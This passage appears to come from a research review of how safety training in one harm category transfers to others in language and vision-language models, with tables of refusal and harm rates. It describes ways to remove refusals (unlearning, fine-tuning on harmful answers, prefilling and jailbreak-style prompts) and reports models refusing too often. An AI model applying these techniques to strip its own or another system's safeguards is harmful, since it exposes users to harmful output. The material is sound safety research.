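| 100 | 1.84 ± 0.09 | 1.82 ± 0.20 | 1.59 ± 0.13 |
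| 150 | 1.48 ± 0.11 | 1.32 ± 0.06 | 1.19 ± 0.14 |
| 250 | 0.95 ± 0.09 | 0.88 ± 0.07 | 0.80 ± 0.08 |
| 500 | 0.64 ± 0.04 | 0.64 ± 0.04 | 0.61 ± 0.06 |
| 1,000 | 0.57 ± 0.03 | 0.53 ± 0.02 | 0.53 ± 0.04 |

Pham and colleagues call categorical diversity crucial, but these figures don't support so strong a claim. The largest gain from balancing was 0.16 points, at 150 examples, and the intervals overlap heavily at most other sizes. Increasing the number of random examples from 50 to 250 lowered the score by 1.21 points. On a second test, with prompts altered to get around refusals, balancing 150 examples cut the rate of unsafe answers from 27.4% to 23.4%, and keeping only refusals cut it to 20.4%.

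The small effect of balancing is consistent with the large gap between narrow and broad training on Mistral-7B. A random draw from a mixed pool already contains most categories, so balancing it changes the mixture much less than replacing everything with harassment data. Together, the two experiments suggest that including a category at all matters much more than giving every category an equal share. Balancing could still help rare categories without this showing in the averages, because a random draw of 50 or 100 examples might miss those categories entirely. The researchers also found that too many safety examples led models to reject harmless questions.

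### Leaving out one kind of harm

Some vision-language models, which take images as well as text, can answer by marking a point or drawing a box on an image instead of writing a sentence. A robot or a computer-use agent can act on that point or box directly. In *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models*, Shayegani, Krishna and colleagues (2026) gave five such models harmful requests that asked for either a written answer or a location. In one example, a model declined to say which part of a room would let someone inject drugs unnoticed, but drew a box around it when asked for a location. On average, the models' refusal rate was 31 to 59 percentage points lower when the answer was a point or a box, depending on the kind of harm.

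The researchers then fine-tuned one of the models, Qwen3-VL-8B, to refuse in both forms. Their full training mixture had 120 refusals, 1,400 good answers to harmless requests on sensitive topics, and 1,548 ordinary location tasks. The refused requests involved direct harm or social bias, such as picking out a person in a photograph based on a stereotype. A third category of harm, which they call situational safety, appeared only in the tests. It includes requests such as choosing an object to put on a conveyor belt so that it hits someone.

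To measure transfer, they removed all the data for direct harm or all the data for bias, and trained again from the original model. This leave-one-out design shows what a model loses when one kind of data is missing and the rest stays the same. The first three columns of figures show how often the model refused harmful requests for a given box, as a percentage, so higher is safer. The last column gives the false refusal rate on MOSSBench, a set of harmless but risky-looking requests that come with images.

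| Training data | Direct harm | Social bias | Situational harm | False refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 9.7% | 15.0% | 4.9% | 15.3% |
| Full mixture | 96.5% | 92.8% | 68.9% | 24.7% |
| Direct harm only | 93.5% | 73.4% | 82.9% | 26.3% |
| Bias only | 78.5% | 90.7% | 25.6% | 26.3% |

Transfer was strong in both directions between the two trained domains. Training on direct-harm data alone achieved about 75% of the full mixture's improvement on bias, and training on bias data alone achieved about 79% of the mixture's improvement on direct harm. These shares are similar to those for harassment and chemical harm in Mistral-7B, although the models, tests and harms differ. However, the direct-harm data came from a dataset with 15 harm categories, so training on "direct harm only" is closer to broad training with one category missing.

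The two narrow models differed more on situational harm, where training on direct-harm data raised the refusal rate from 4.9% to 82.9% and training on bias data raised it only to 25.6%. Direct-harm and situational-harm requests are both for help with causing harm on purpose, whereas bias requests are for judgments of people based on their appearance. The bias-only model also had fewer refusals to learn from, 50 compared with 70 for the direct-harm model, and all of them were in box form.

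Neither narrow mixture had a lower false refusal rate on MOSSBench than the full one. In tests within each domain, each narrow model refused harmless requests slightly more often than the other in the domain for which it had seen no harmless examples. The direct-harm model refused 3.3% of harmless bias requests, compared with 0.3% for the bias-only model, and the bias-only model refused 4.0% of harmless direct-harm requests, compared with 1.7% for the direct-harm model. With 300 requests in each test, these gaps amount to 9 and 7 requests, which is too few to be conclusive.

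### Refusals that depend on the form of the answer

Shayegani and colleagues also varied the form of the safety data. One version had only the text examples, and another had only the box examples. Other versions left out the harmless requests or the location tasks.

| Training data | Refusals of harmful box requests (direct harm / bias / situational) | Refusals of harmful text questions (direct harm / bias / situational) | False refusal rate on MOSSBench |
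|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 9.7 / 15.0 / 4.9% | 78.0 / 88.8 / 45.7% | 15.3% |
| Full mixture | 96.5 / 92.8 / 68.9% | 92.9 / 93.0 / 79.9% | 24.7% |
| Text safety data only | 1.8 / 0.0 / 3.0% | 86.5 / 88.3 / 63.4% | 27.3% |
| Box safety data only | 94.2 / 91.7 / 71.3% | 95.6 / 96.3 / 84.8% | 55.0% |
| No harmless requests on sensitive topics | 99.8 / 99.8 / 100.0% | 99.4 / 100.0 / 98.8% | 91.3% |

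The model trained on text refusals refused fewer harmful box requests than the original model did, including requests about direct harm, which was the topic of its training refusals. Training on box refusals, by contrast, strongly transferred to text, making the model refuse more there too. The comparison is uneven because the text-only version had just 20 refusals and the box-only version had 100. But those 20 raised refusals of text questions about direct harm by 8.5 points and situational harm by 17.7 points, so a shortage of refusals cannot be the whole reason text refusals did not transfer to boxes.

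A transfer matrix for harm categories can make a model look safer than it is if every cell is based on text answers. The model can learn to refuse, in writing, a kind of harm that its safety training didn't cover, and still carry out a kind that the training did cover when the output is a location or an action.

To limit false refusals, the harmless training examples had to resemble the harmful ones in both topic and form. Box safety data alone raised the false refusal rate on MOSSBench to 55.0%, because that version had no harmless requests with text answers. Without any harmless requests on sensitive topics, the model refused 91.3% of MOSSBench and every harmless request for a box in the bias test. Only 120 refusals in the training set caused this, and the 1,548 ordinary location tasks alongside them did little to prevent it.

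The same experiment also produced a clearly misleading safety score. When the researchers removed the location tasks and all the harmless box examples, the model's refusal rate on harmful box requests was at least 98.8% in every domain. But the judge counted empty answers as refusals, and the model had almost stopped drawing boxes. Its success rate on an ordinary location test fell from 65.5% to 6.7%.

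### Possible cases of interference

None of the Mistral-7B models became more harmful in any category than the helpful-only model. But the helpful-only model already gave harmful answers 85.7% to 97.6% of the time, so this experiment could hardly have shown safety data for one category increasing harm in another. A fair test has to start with a model that is already reasonably safe and add data for one more category.

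The image experiment comes close to this. Adding the bias data to the direct-harm data lowered the refusal rate on situational harm from 82.9% to 68.9% for boxes and from 89.0% to 79.9% for text. The test had 164 requests, so the model complied with 23 more requests in box form and 15 more in text. The standard errors of these drops are about 5 and 4 points, so chance in the choice of test requests is unlikely to explain the drop for boxes. A second training run might still have given a different result.

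The added bias data contained 50 refusals and 600 harmless requests that the model should answer. Shayegani and colleagues wrote neutral facts into these requests so that the model could identify the right person without relying on a stereotype. Learning to answer them may have made the model more likely to comply in other doubtful cases. This would be a side effect of the harmless examples rather than interference from safety data.

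Two other results from the same paper suggest that the harmless examples lowered refusal rates. The bias-only model refused 83.2% of harmful text questions about bias, while the original model refused 88.8%. All 50 of its bias refusals were in box form, but 400 of its harmless bias examples had text answers, so it had learned only to comply in text. When the researchers trained Qwen3-VL-8B on 300 refusals with the same 1,400 harmless requests, it refused 89.6% of situational box requests. Those refusals also used a different format, with dummy coordinates, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the number of refusals. Training once with only the 50 bias refusals added, and once with only the 600 harmless requests added, would separate the effects of the refusals and the harmless requests.

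An older experiment, from *The Multilingual Alignment Prism* (Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues, 2024), has a similar pattern and a similar problem. Native speakers of eight languages supplied harmful prompts and marked each one as a global harm, which people anywhere would recognise, or a local one, which depends on a culture or its history. For example, a question about how to build a bomb is global, while a question in Filipino about why the Badjao should not receive an education is local, because the reader has to know that they are an indigenous group whom the school system has neglected.

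The researchers trained Aya 23, an 8-billion-parameter multilingual model, on global harms only, on local harms only, or on both. They used supervised fine-tuning alone or followed it with preference training. The table gives harm rates, with the reduction from the original model in brackets.

| Method and test | Global data only | Local data only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, global harms | 12.7% (−64.8%) | 11.0% (−69.5%) | 12.6% (−65.1%) |
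| Fine-tuning, local harms | 11.4% (−56.7%) | 10.9% (−58.6%) | 10.5% (−60.1%) |
| Preference training, global harms | 12.2% (−66.2%) | 8.0% (−77.8%) | 12.9% (−64.3%) |
| Preference training, local harms | 10.7% (−59.3%) | 7.6% (−71.1%) | 10.6% (−59.7%) |

Each kind of data clearly reduced both kinds of harm. Surprisingly, after preference training, local data alone reduced global harms more than global data alone or the two together. The harm rate for global requests was 8.0% with local data alone and 12.9% with both, which would be interference if the combined run had simply added global data to the local data.

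That conclusion requires knowing the size of each training set. The main text gives 5,457 safety examples out of 35,457 for the standard mixture, but no separate figures for the global-only and local-only runs. The researchers started with equal numbers of global and local prompts and used a language model to generate more from them, but they mention that the final training data contained more global harms. They suggest that the number of safety examples could explain part of the difference between runs. If they kept the total constant, the combined run had fewer local examples than the local-only run, and its worse result could be due to global examples replacing local ones.

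The harm rates also depend heavily on the judge. GPT-4 rated 14.4% of a sample of answers from the preference-trained model as harmful, while human annotators rated 30.5% as harmful. Aakanksha and colleagues warn that the judge may be poorly calibrated on local harms. If GPT-4 undercounts harm more in some runs than in others, the ranking of the runs could change. Hate speech or violence can be either global or local, so these two categories are not types of harm in the usual sense. The experiment is therefore better evidence about transfer between cultural settings than about transfer from, say, hate speech to weapons.

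### A refusal habit or a persona

Two explanations could account for transfer this broad. Training on any category may strengthen a general habit of refusing. Alternatively, safety data may lead the model to adopt a character who objects to harm and who applies the same values to new kinds of requests.

Del Pinal and colleagues favour the second explanation. They build on the persona selection model, the hypothesis that a language model learns to imitate many characters from its original training text and later training selects one of them. The main support for this idea came from earlier work on emergent misalignment, in which training models on a narrow kind of bad behaviour made them misbehave broadly. Del Pinal and colleagues looked for the reverse effect, which they called emergent alignment.

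The evidence comes from the 360 ethical statements. The helpful-only model agreed with 63% of the deontological statements and 61% of the utilitarian ones. After training on harassment prompts with consequentialist responses, it agreed with 32% of the deontological statements and 84% of the utilitarian ones. After training on the same prompts with deontological responses, it agreed with 96% and 35%, respectively. Learning only to refuse would not change a model's opinion about whether outcomes justify breaking rules, so something in the content of the responses evidently carried over to questions far removed from harassment.

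But the models may have learned a style of argument rather than a character. The training responses openly argue from one ethical theory, and the models may repeat those arguments whenever a question touches on morals. One model trained only on harassment data began its reasoning about a statement with "From a consequentialist perspective". A model could learn to talk this way without becoming any more or less likely to explain how to make a weapon.

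The harm rates fit the persona explanation poorly in one respect, because a more distinct ethical persona did not mean a lower harm rate. The researchers measured how much further each model had moved towards its own ethical theory than towards the others. Among the broad models, this gap was largest for the consequentialist model, at 49 points, and zero for the virtue-ethics model, yet the virtue-ethics model was the safest. This result is not decisive, because the helpful-only model already agreed with 93% of the virtue-ethics statements, so training could not raise its agreement much further.

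The misinformation results are a better argument for the persona explanation, though the researchers do not emphasize them. All four harassment-only models trained on the same prompts, but their harm rates on misinformation ranged from 9.3% for virtue ethics to 51.9% for Subordinate. The difference is too large to be due to chance, and it fits the values in the constitutions. Truthfulness is a central virtue in the virtue-ethics constitution, while under the Subordinate one the model is supposed to leave ultimate ends to the user.

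Differences in wording might also explain this gap. In the co-worker example, the virtue-ethics response opens with "I will not help you", whereas the Subordinate response starts by saying that ruining a reputation would be dishonest and then gives advice. According to the gradient theory, a fixed opening refusal should spread more easily. Whatever helped the virtue-ethics model on misinformation gave it no advantage on chemical and biological requests, where both models trained only on harassment data had a harm rate of 44.3%.

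The image experiments are the best evidence for the habit explanation. A character who objects to harm should refuse whether the answer is a sentence or a box, but training on text refusals had no effect on whether the model drew boxes. A second model in the study, VisionReasoner-7B, writes out its reasoning before it answers. Before the researchers did any safety fine-tuning, its reasoning argued for refusal on 64.5% of the harmful bias requests, but it still drew a box in more than 99% of cases. The near-total refusal when the researchers left out the harmless examples also looks more like a habit applied too widely than like a character with good judgement.

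Shayegani and colleagues also examined the models' internal states. They took the direction that separates the states for harmful text prompts from those for harmless ones, and found that fine-tuning moved the states for harmful requests along it in all three domains, including the situational domain, which was missing from training. The states for harmless requests moved little. One would expect this if the domains share a refusal mechanism, but the direction could also represent recognition of harm, which a persona would depend on too. Refusal unlearning also tests for a shared mechanism, but it removes refusals in one category instead of adding them, then checks whether refusals survive in others.

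The evidence best fits a refusal habit that is stronger the more closely a new request resembles the training examples in topic, wording and form of answer. A habit that applied equally to every harmful request would not explain why harassment data increased refusals much less for chemical and cyber requests than for most others. The reasons given in the training responses seem to matter for some categories, and they clearly shape what a model writes about ethics.

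The experiments did not include models trained on the same harassment prompts with a plain refusal and no moral reasoning, which would be the most direct test of the persona explanation. If those models were as safe on chemical, cyber and misinformation requests as the ones with constitutions, a persona would not be needed to explain the fall in harm. If they were less safe at the same false refusal rate, the moral reasoning in the responses would explain part of the fall.

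## Experiments that remove or steer refusals in one category

Another way to look for a shared refusal habit is to weaken a model's existing refusals in one harm category and test the others. If cyber and biology refusals depended on separate parts of the model, removing the cyber refusals would not affect the biology ones. If the biology refusals weaken too, the two categories depend on at least some of the same parts, and new safety data for one could affect the other through those parts.

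Removing refusals may affect other categories differently than adding safety data does. Suppose a model has a general refusal step, and a developer's extra cyber data only improves the model's recognition of hacking requests. That data would improve only cyber safety, while an intervention that broke the general step would remove refusals in every category. Spillover from removal is therefore evidence that transfer could happen, but it doesn't predict how much transfer a given amount of new safety data would produce.

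Interest in a shared mechanism grew after Arditi and colleagues reported in 2024 that a single direction controls refusal in language models. A direction is a pattern of change in the numbers that make up a model's internal state. Erasing this direction made models answer many kinds of harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Taken literally, the result would mean that changing refusals in one category always affects the others. Later work complicated that picture. For example, *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* reported that refusal directions differ somewhat between categories.

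### Unlearning refusals for cybersecurity or physical safety

Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025), in *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment*, removed refusals from two open models of about 7 billion parameters, Mistral-7B-v0.3 and Qwen2.5-7B. In separate experiments, they targeted cybersecurity and a category they call "safety", which their instructions for sorting the prompts define as physical safety rather than harm in general. The questions in the "safety" category range from how to make a nail bomb to whether to put a fork in a wall socket.

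For cybersecurity, they took 1,400 prompts from CyberSecEval, a public test of cyber misuse, and kept the ones that each model refused, about 620 for Mistral and 700 for Qwen. For physical safety, they gathered 637 prompts from several public collections. They then trained each model to make its own refusals less likely, using a method called negative preference optimisation. It needs no harmful answers. For a prompt x with refusal y, let r be the probability of the refusal under the model in training, divided by its probability under the original model. The loss is

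−(2/β) log σ(−β log r), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)),

and β is a positive constant. Differentiating it shows that each step pushes down the log-probability of the refusal with a weight of 2r^β/(1 + r^β). The weight is 1 at the start, when r = 1. With β = 1, it drops to 0.18 once the refusal is a tenth as likely as before. Training therefore eases off by itself, which limits the damage to the rest of the model. As a further precaution, the researchers used only versions of the model that had lost less than 3% on a sample of MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

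Another language model judged the results in seven categories. In five of them, the score is the percentage of prompts the model refused or deflected. For bias and toxicity, it is the percentage of answers the judge did not find biased or toxic. Higher scores are safer in every row except the last, which gives the false refusal rate on XSTest.

| Test | Mistral: original | Mistral: cyber removed | Mistral: physical removed | Qwen: original | Qwen: cyber removed | Qwen: physical removed |
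|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 67.0 | 6.0 | 10.0 | 93.0 | 10.0 | 13.0 |
| Physical safety | 94.0 | 64.0 | 36.6 | 98.0 | 91.0 | 18.3 |
| Bias | 96.5 | 94.5 | 39.5 | 100 | 94.5 | 62.0 |
| Toxicity | 100 | 99.0 | 96.5 | 100 | 100 | 71.0 |
| Medical and legal | 45.8 | 39.6 | 16.7 | 41.7 | 41.7 | 33.3 |
| Sensitive content | 22.8 | 23.7 | 16.7 | 35.0 | 24.6 | 7.0 |
| Privacy | 28.0 | 28.0 | 9.5 | 32.0 | 32.0 | 25.0 |
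| XSTest (harmless) | 42.0 | 44.5 | 34.5 | 51.5 | 47.0 | 10.5 |

Removing cyber refusals had a fairly narrow effect. Physical-safety scores fell 30 points in Mistral and 7 in Qwen, while most other scores barely moved. Mistral's 2-point drop on bias amounts to four of the 200 test questions. Removing physical-safety refusals lowered every other score in both models. It cut cyber refusals to 10% in Mistral and 13% in Qwen, almost as low as unlearning cyber refusals directly did.

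Relative to the size of each intervention, removing physical-safety refusals affected cyber refusals more than the reverse. For every point of cyber refusals that the cyber training removed, Mistral lost about half a point of physical-safety refusals, and Qwen lost less than a tenth of a point. For every point of physical-safety refusals removed, both models lost about one point of cyber refusals.

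A similar spillover appeared when the researchers fine-tuned the models on harmful answers, which is a more common way to break refusals than unlearning. Fine-tuning on harmful answers about physical safety cut Mistral's refusal rate on cyber requests to 17% and its bias score to 45%.

### Why physical safety spread further than cybersecurity

Gradient overlap is the same in both directions, so it can't explain the asymmetry on its own. Mushtaq and colleagues looked for an explanation in the models' internal states from before the intervention. For each of the two categories, they recorded the state at the last token of 200 prompts and calculated the direction along which those states varied most. They measured the cosine similarity between this direction and the states for prompts in the other categories. They did this at layer 5 because earlier work suggested that the processing that determines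 whether a model refuses starts at about that depth.

In Mistral, the cyber direction was most similar to the states for physical-safety prompts, while the physical-safety direction was similar to the states for every other category. This matches the pattern of lost refusals. If the match held more widely, a developer could predict which categories a change would affect without retraining the model. But two interventions are too few to establish a correlation, and the researchers examined only one layer, which they chose in advance. The direction along which prompts vary most may also reflect their topic or sentence structure rather than refusal.

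The training data may be a simpler explanation. All the cyber prompts came from one benchmark and covered two kinds of attack, so a model could learn to make an exception for similar prompts. The physical-safety prompts came from several collections and probably varied more in wording and intent, which makes a narrow exception harder to learn. Unlearning also discouraged some sound advice that was not a refusal in the ordinary sense. For example, before unlearning, Qwen answered the question about the wall socket by saying that one should never do it and explaining why.

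The false refusal rates fit this explanation. Removing physical-safety refusals cut Qwen's rate on XSTest from 51.5% to 10.5%, so the model had become less cautious in general. Removing cyber refusals changed the rate by less than 5 points in either model, and raised it slightly in Mistral.

Part of the asymmetry in Qwen may also come from the training method. The cyber run used LoRA, but LoRA failed for physical safety because Qwen began declining in a new way. When asked about the wall socket, it produced a web page with the error "403 Forbidden". The researchers therefore retrained all of Qwen's parameters for that category, and such a large change could affect other categories more, whatever the topic. Both Mistral runs used LoRA, so the asymmetry there needs a different explanation.

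### Restoring the other refusals

Mushtaq and colleagues next tried to remove physical-safety refusals without losing the others. They used a form of replay, adding harmless instructions and refusals from the other categories, in equal proportions, to the training data so that the model would relearn those refusals while unlearning the physical-safety ones. They tried one, two and three added examples for every unlearned refusal, and reported the best result.

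| Score after removing physical-safety refusals | Physical safety | Cybersecurity | Bias | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, original model | 94.0 | 67.0 | 96.5 | 28.0 |
| Mistral, unlearning alone | 36.6 | 10.0 | 39.5 | 9.5 |
| Mistral, unlearning with other refusals | 40.9 | 69.5 | 56.5 | 18.0 |
| Mistral, harmful answers with other refusals | 27.7 | 99.0 | 96.0 | 43.0 |
| Qwen, original model | 98.0 | 93.0 | 100 | 32.0 |
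| Qwen, unlearning alone | 18.3 | 13.0 | 62.0 | 25.0 |
| Qwen, unlearning with other refusals | 16.1 | 55.0 | 70.0 | 25.0 |
| Qwen, harmful answers with other refusals | 16.1 | 75.0 | 85.0 | 35.5 |

With unlearning, the repair restored cyber refusals completely in Mistral and about halfway in Qwen, but bias scores recovered much less in both. With harmful answers instead of unlearning, Mistral's bias score recovered fully, and its cyber refusals rose well above their original level.

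That version of Mistral refused 99% of cyber requests and only 27.7% of physical-safety requests. The model treated the two categories almost oppositely once the training data covered both, despite whatever they have in common. Spillover affects categories that the training data don't cover. A developer who worries that new data for one category will disturb another can therefore include examples of both, although the results for Qwen show that a modest number may not be enough.

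### Pruning the weights that produce harmful answers

A model's safety depends on whether it is able to write harmful answers, as well as on whether it refuses. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content Using a Distinct, Unified Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested whether that ability is shared between categories of harm. They pruned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and two Qwen2.5 models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, setting chosen weights to zero.

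To choose the weights, they made each model produce harmful answers and calculated a score for every weight W:

score = W × ∂L/∂W,

where L is the loss on the harmful answers. Setting W to zero changes it by −W, so to first order the loss changes by minus the score. A strongly negative score therefore marks a weight whose removal would make the harmful answers less likely. The researchers took the most negative weights and spared any that mattered for ordinary instructions. The final set was tiny, at about 0.0005% of the parameters, or roughly 40,000 weights in an 8-billion-parameter model.

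To test across categories, they chose weights using one kind of harm and measured the effect on another. The categories were malware, hate speech, physical harm, privacy violation and adult content. They excluded overlapping prompts more carefully than most studies do. For example, when testing how weights chosen using malware prompts affected privacy, they removed any malware prompt that also involved stealing personal information, first with a language model and then by hand. They also removed privacy test prompts that involved malware.

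Pruning the weights chosen using any one category substantially reduced harmful output in all the others. The sets chosen using different categories also overlapped much more with one another than with the weights for answering trivia questions. Pruning random weights of similar size and location did not change harmful output, so the effect depended on which weights the researchers removed.

This is stronger evidence of sharing than the unlearning results in one respect, because general caution cannot easily explain it. The researchers measured harm under attacks that get around refusals. In one attack, prefilling, the attacker writes the opening words of a harmful answer and the model continues it. In another, the researchers first pruned the weights responsible for refusal. When both attacks were used together, pruning weights chosen from all harm categories could cut the harm score by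 97% in Llama and 92% to 97% in the Qwen models, while lowering trivia accuracy by at most 10 points.

But Orgad and colleagues removed the ability to write harmful answers, while most safety data teach a model to refuse. The two depend on largely different weights. The sets they found for writing harmful answers, refusing, explaining harm and detecting it had pairwise overlaps below 0.033 on a scale from 0 to 1. The weights for refusing were also concentrated in a few layers. Pruning them in five neighbouring layers of Llama's 32 disabled refusals as fully as pruning them throughout the model, and six or seven layers were enough in the Qwen models. The researchers compare refusal to a gate in front of abilities the model still has. A single gate would explain why refusals in many categories fall together, but this part of the study scored all five categories as one, so it can't show whether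 some have their own gates.

Safety training appears to affect how compact the harmful-answer weights are. Orgad and colleagues compared successive versions of OLMo-3-7B, an open model with a published version from each stage of training. With refusals disabled and the same 10-point loss in trivia accuracy, pruning could cut the harm score by only 38.5% after supervised fine-tuning and by 94.1% after preference training. If preference training gathers harmful abilities into a common set of weights, its effects may spread across categories in a way that the effects of plain refusal examples would not. But the stages also differ in data and length, and the researchers say that finding the cause still requires a controlled comparison.

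They also found that pruning separates harmful output from useful abilities more cleanly in larger models, and suggest that as models grow, changes aimed at one kind of harm may increasingly affect all kinds. The evidence for this is indirect, because they compared models from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters by how far harmful output could fall without a loss of general ability. Measuring how changes aimed at one category affect the others at each size would be a better test.

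Pruning worsened the models' responses to harmless questions in a neighbouring domain. The researchers wrote ordinary questions about money, modelled on the kinds of financial request that models learn to refuse. Llama refused 2.3% of them before pruning and 70.1% after it. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen model still answered nearly all of them, but it now began 73% of its replies with an apology. General benchmarks had shown little loss, so they would not have revealed this problem.

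### Harm signals specific to one category

In *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026) looked for signals specific to one category of harm, such as adult content. A model would have no separate signals of this kind if it represented every category in the same way. The researchers studied three models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They built on earlier evidence that models represent whether a request is harmful separately from whether to refuse it.

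The researchers wrote 100 pairs of prompts for each of 11 harm categories. Both prompts in a pair have nearly the same form and topic, but only one is harmful. One pair asks for a plan to grow either illegal cannabis or heirloom tomatoes in a hidden indoor operation. Subtracting the average internal state for the harmless prompts from the average for the harmful ones gives a harm vector v_c for category c. The same calculation on a mixture of all categories gives a general harm vector. If ĝ is the general vector scaled to length 1, the part specific to the category is

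residual = v_c − (v_c · ĝ) ĝ.

For example, if ĝ is (1, 0) and a category's harm vector is (3, 1), the residual is (0, 1), which contains none of the general signal in that layer.

They then added each residual to the model's internal states while it processed harmless requests. In one test, they asked the model whether the request could cause harm. The residuals for adult content and for hate, harassment and violence made all three models much more likely to answer yes. Those for child abuse, physical harm, illegal activity and privacy had smaller effects, and the other five, which include malware and fraud, had little or no effect. The categories ranked in nearly the same order in every model, with rank correlations from 0.89 to 0.97 (1 would be an identical order).

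In another test, the researchers counted how often the added signal made a model refuse a harmless request. The results were less consistent across models, with correlations from 0.59 to 0.80. Models also did not always refuse requests they judged harmful. In Qwen, the residual for hate raised the share of harmless requests judged harmful by 60.6 percentage points but caused refusals only 1.0% of the time. The residual for illegal activity raised that share by 5.1 points but caused refusals 7.1% of the time.

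These results weaken the case for a single mechanism, but they are compatible with a shared final step. Park and colleagues followed each added residual through the later layers and found that it usually increased the general harm signal there more than random directions did. A category-specific signal early in the model can therefore contribute to a common signal later. If so, safety data that improve recognition of one kind of harm would mostly help that category, while data that change how the model responds after it detects harm would affect many categories.

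The malware result seems to conflict with the unlearning experiment. If a model has almost no harm signal specific to malware, its cyber refusals should depend on the general signal, and removing them should have badly weakened refusals in other categories. Yet the damage was narrow. One possible explanation is that a model can learn to stop refusing when it detects that a prompt is about computers, while leaving its general response to harm unchanged. The residual for malware could carry this topic information. The two studies used different models and categories, so this is only a conjecture.

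Park and colleagues also tested only adding signals to harmless prompts, not removing them from harmful ones. They therefore showed that a category's own signal can cause a refusal, but not that refusals normally depend on it. They had to steer Qwen more than twice as strongly as the other two models to see much effect, and strong steering may create states that never occur in normal use.

### Conflicts between categories in image generation

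None of these experiments found clear interference. *When Safety Collides* (Xiang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) reports something close to it in text-to-image models. The paper studies guidance applied during image generation, without any safety training, so its results do not show what adding training data for a category would do.

An image generator of this kind starts with random noise and removes a little at each step. Safety guidance also calculates the step the model would take if the prompt consisted of harmful keywords, such as "violence" or "nudity", and steers the picture away from that step. Existing systems usually put the keywords for all harms into one list. Xiang and colleagues ran 500 prompts for sexual content through Stable Diffusion 1.5 and varied the keywords it should avoid. They repeated the test with a more detailed keyword list, with a method that removes harmful meaning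 from the prompt instead, and with the newer Stable Diffusion 3. The table gives the percentage of harmful images.

| Category the guidance avoids | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Detailed keywords | Prompt-based method | Stable Diffusion 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.2 | 67.2 | 67.2 | 51.0 |
| Hate | 72.4 | 67.4 | 72.6 | 50.2 |
| Violence | 59.4 | 58.2 | 68.8 | 40.4 |
| Sexual content | 3.2 | 2.8 | 32.6 | 7.8 |
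| Hate and sexual content | 5.8 | 28.2 | 41.0 | 13.2 |
| All seven categories | 48.8 | 25.8 | 63.0 | 18.2 |

Guidance against hate raised the rate of harmful images from 67.2% to 72.4%. The researchers say this happens because the directions for different harms sometimes point in opposite ways, so moving away from hate can mean moving towards sexual content. The 5.2-point increase is small, and with 500 prompts its standard error is about 3 points if the two results are independent. The increase appeared again with the prompt-based method, but it almost disappeared with the detailed keywords and did not occur in Stable Diffusion 3.

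Guidance for the wrong category still helped on violent prompts. Stable Diffusion 1.5 produced harmful images for 52.8% of these prompts with no guidance, 34.6% with guidance against hate, 26.4% with guidance against sexual content and 6.2% with guidance against violence. Most mismatched guidance in this study therefore acted like weak transfer, and harm rose only for particular pairs of categories.

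The loss from combining categories is much better established. On sexual prompts, guidance against all seven harms was far weaker than guidance against sexual content alone in every version of the test. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, the rate was 3.2% with guidance against sexual content alone and 48.8% with guidance against all seven harms. The combined keywords produce a single direction, in which the categories' contributions partly cancel. This resembles displacement more than interference, since each category gets a smaller share of a limited correction.

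Xiang and colleagues avoided much of this loss by choosing the one category that best matched the partly formed image at each step. On 3,443 harmful prompts, this cut the rate of harmful images from 25.2% with the combined guidance to 9.8%. The combined guidance had failed largely because it used the same direction for every prompt. A trained language model can instead learn different responses to different prompts. Mistral, for example, refused nearly all cyber requests but answered most of those about physical safety.

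## Refusals of harmless requests in nearby domains

A model can learn to treat two harm categories differently, but it has more difficulty telling a harmful cyber request from a harmless one, because such requests often share a topic and most of their words. Safety data for one harm category can therefore make a model refuse ordinary questions in the same field, and sometimes in other fields.

### From harmful examples to harmless questions

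Suppose a developer adds many training examples in which a user asks, "Can you help me write a program that steals the passwords saved in a browser?" and the model declines. The model should refuse because of the theft, but training makes a refusal more likely after anything these prompts share, including the topic of saved passwords and the phrase "Can you help me write a program".

One user might ask how a browser protects saved passwords, and another might ask for help writing a program that counts bacterial colonies in a photograph. The security question shares a topic with the refused examples, while the biology question shares only their opening phrase. Extra cyber data could make the model refuse either one, though it is probably more likely to refuse the security question. In the gradient theory, the similarity kernel measures this kind of similarity between prompts.

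Models differ greatly in how often they refuse such questions. Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025), in *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, reworded 2,000 borderline prompts while trying to keep their intent, which produced a set of about 10,000 prompts. Llama 2 13B refused 62.2% of them, and Qwen2.5-7B refused 1.9%. Mistral 7B refused few, but it sometimes refused one wording of a request after accepting another. Among close paraphrases that used new words, it refused 18 of the 183 that looked risky (9.8%) and 11 of the 171 that did not (6.4%), a difference that could be due to chance.

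### Refusal triggers

In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) looked for what they call refusal triggers, the harmless parts of harmful training prompts that models learn to associate with refusal. They had GPT-4o list the harmless events in each harmful prompt, then rewrite the prompt with those events intact, changing only enough to remove the harm. For example, a request to break into a locked filing cabinet and steal documents became a request to get documents out of a filing cabinet legally and securely. As a check, they sent each new prompt back to GPT-4o and repeated the extraction if the model did not answer.

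GPT-4o then reworded each trigger at three levels. Level 1 keeps every entity, event and action but uses different words. Level 2 may drop one of these details, and level 3 may drop any number of them. At level 3, the filing-cabinet request became a question about how to obtain documents safely from an office.

The researchers fine-tuned an "uncensored" version of Llama 3, which rarely refuses anything, on

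α × (loss on refusals) + (1 − α) × (loss on harmless answers).

The model trains only on refusals when α = 1, while most of the weight is on harmless answers when α = 0.2. The table shows how often the model refused the harmless prompts.

| Test prompts | Before safety training | α = 1 | α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracted triggers | 3.6% | 100% | 71.4% |
| Level 1 | 3.2% | 100% | 70.6% |
| Level 2 | 3.2% | 99.6% | 64.3% |
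| Level 3 | 2.0% | 96.4% | 45.4% |

With α = 0.2, changing only the words barely affected the refusal rate, while dropping details lowered it by up to 26 percentage points. The model had therefore learned to respond more to the content of the prompts than to their exact wording. With α = 1, it refused nearly everything, so rewording the prompts could have little effect.

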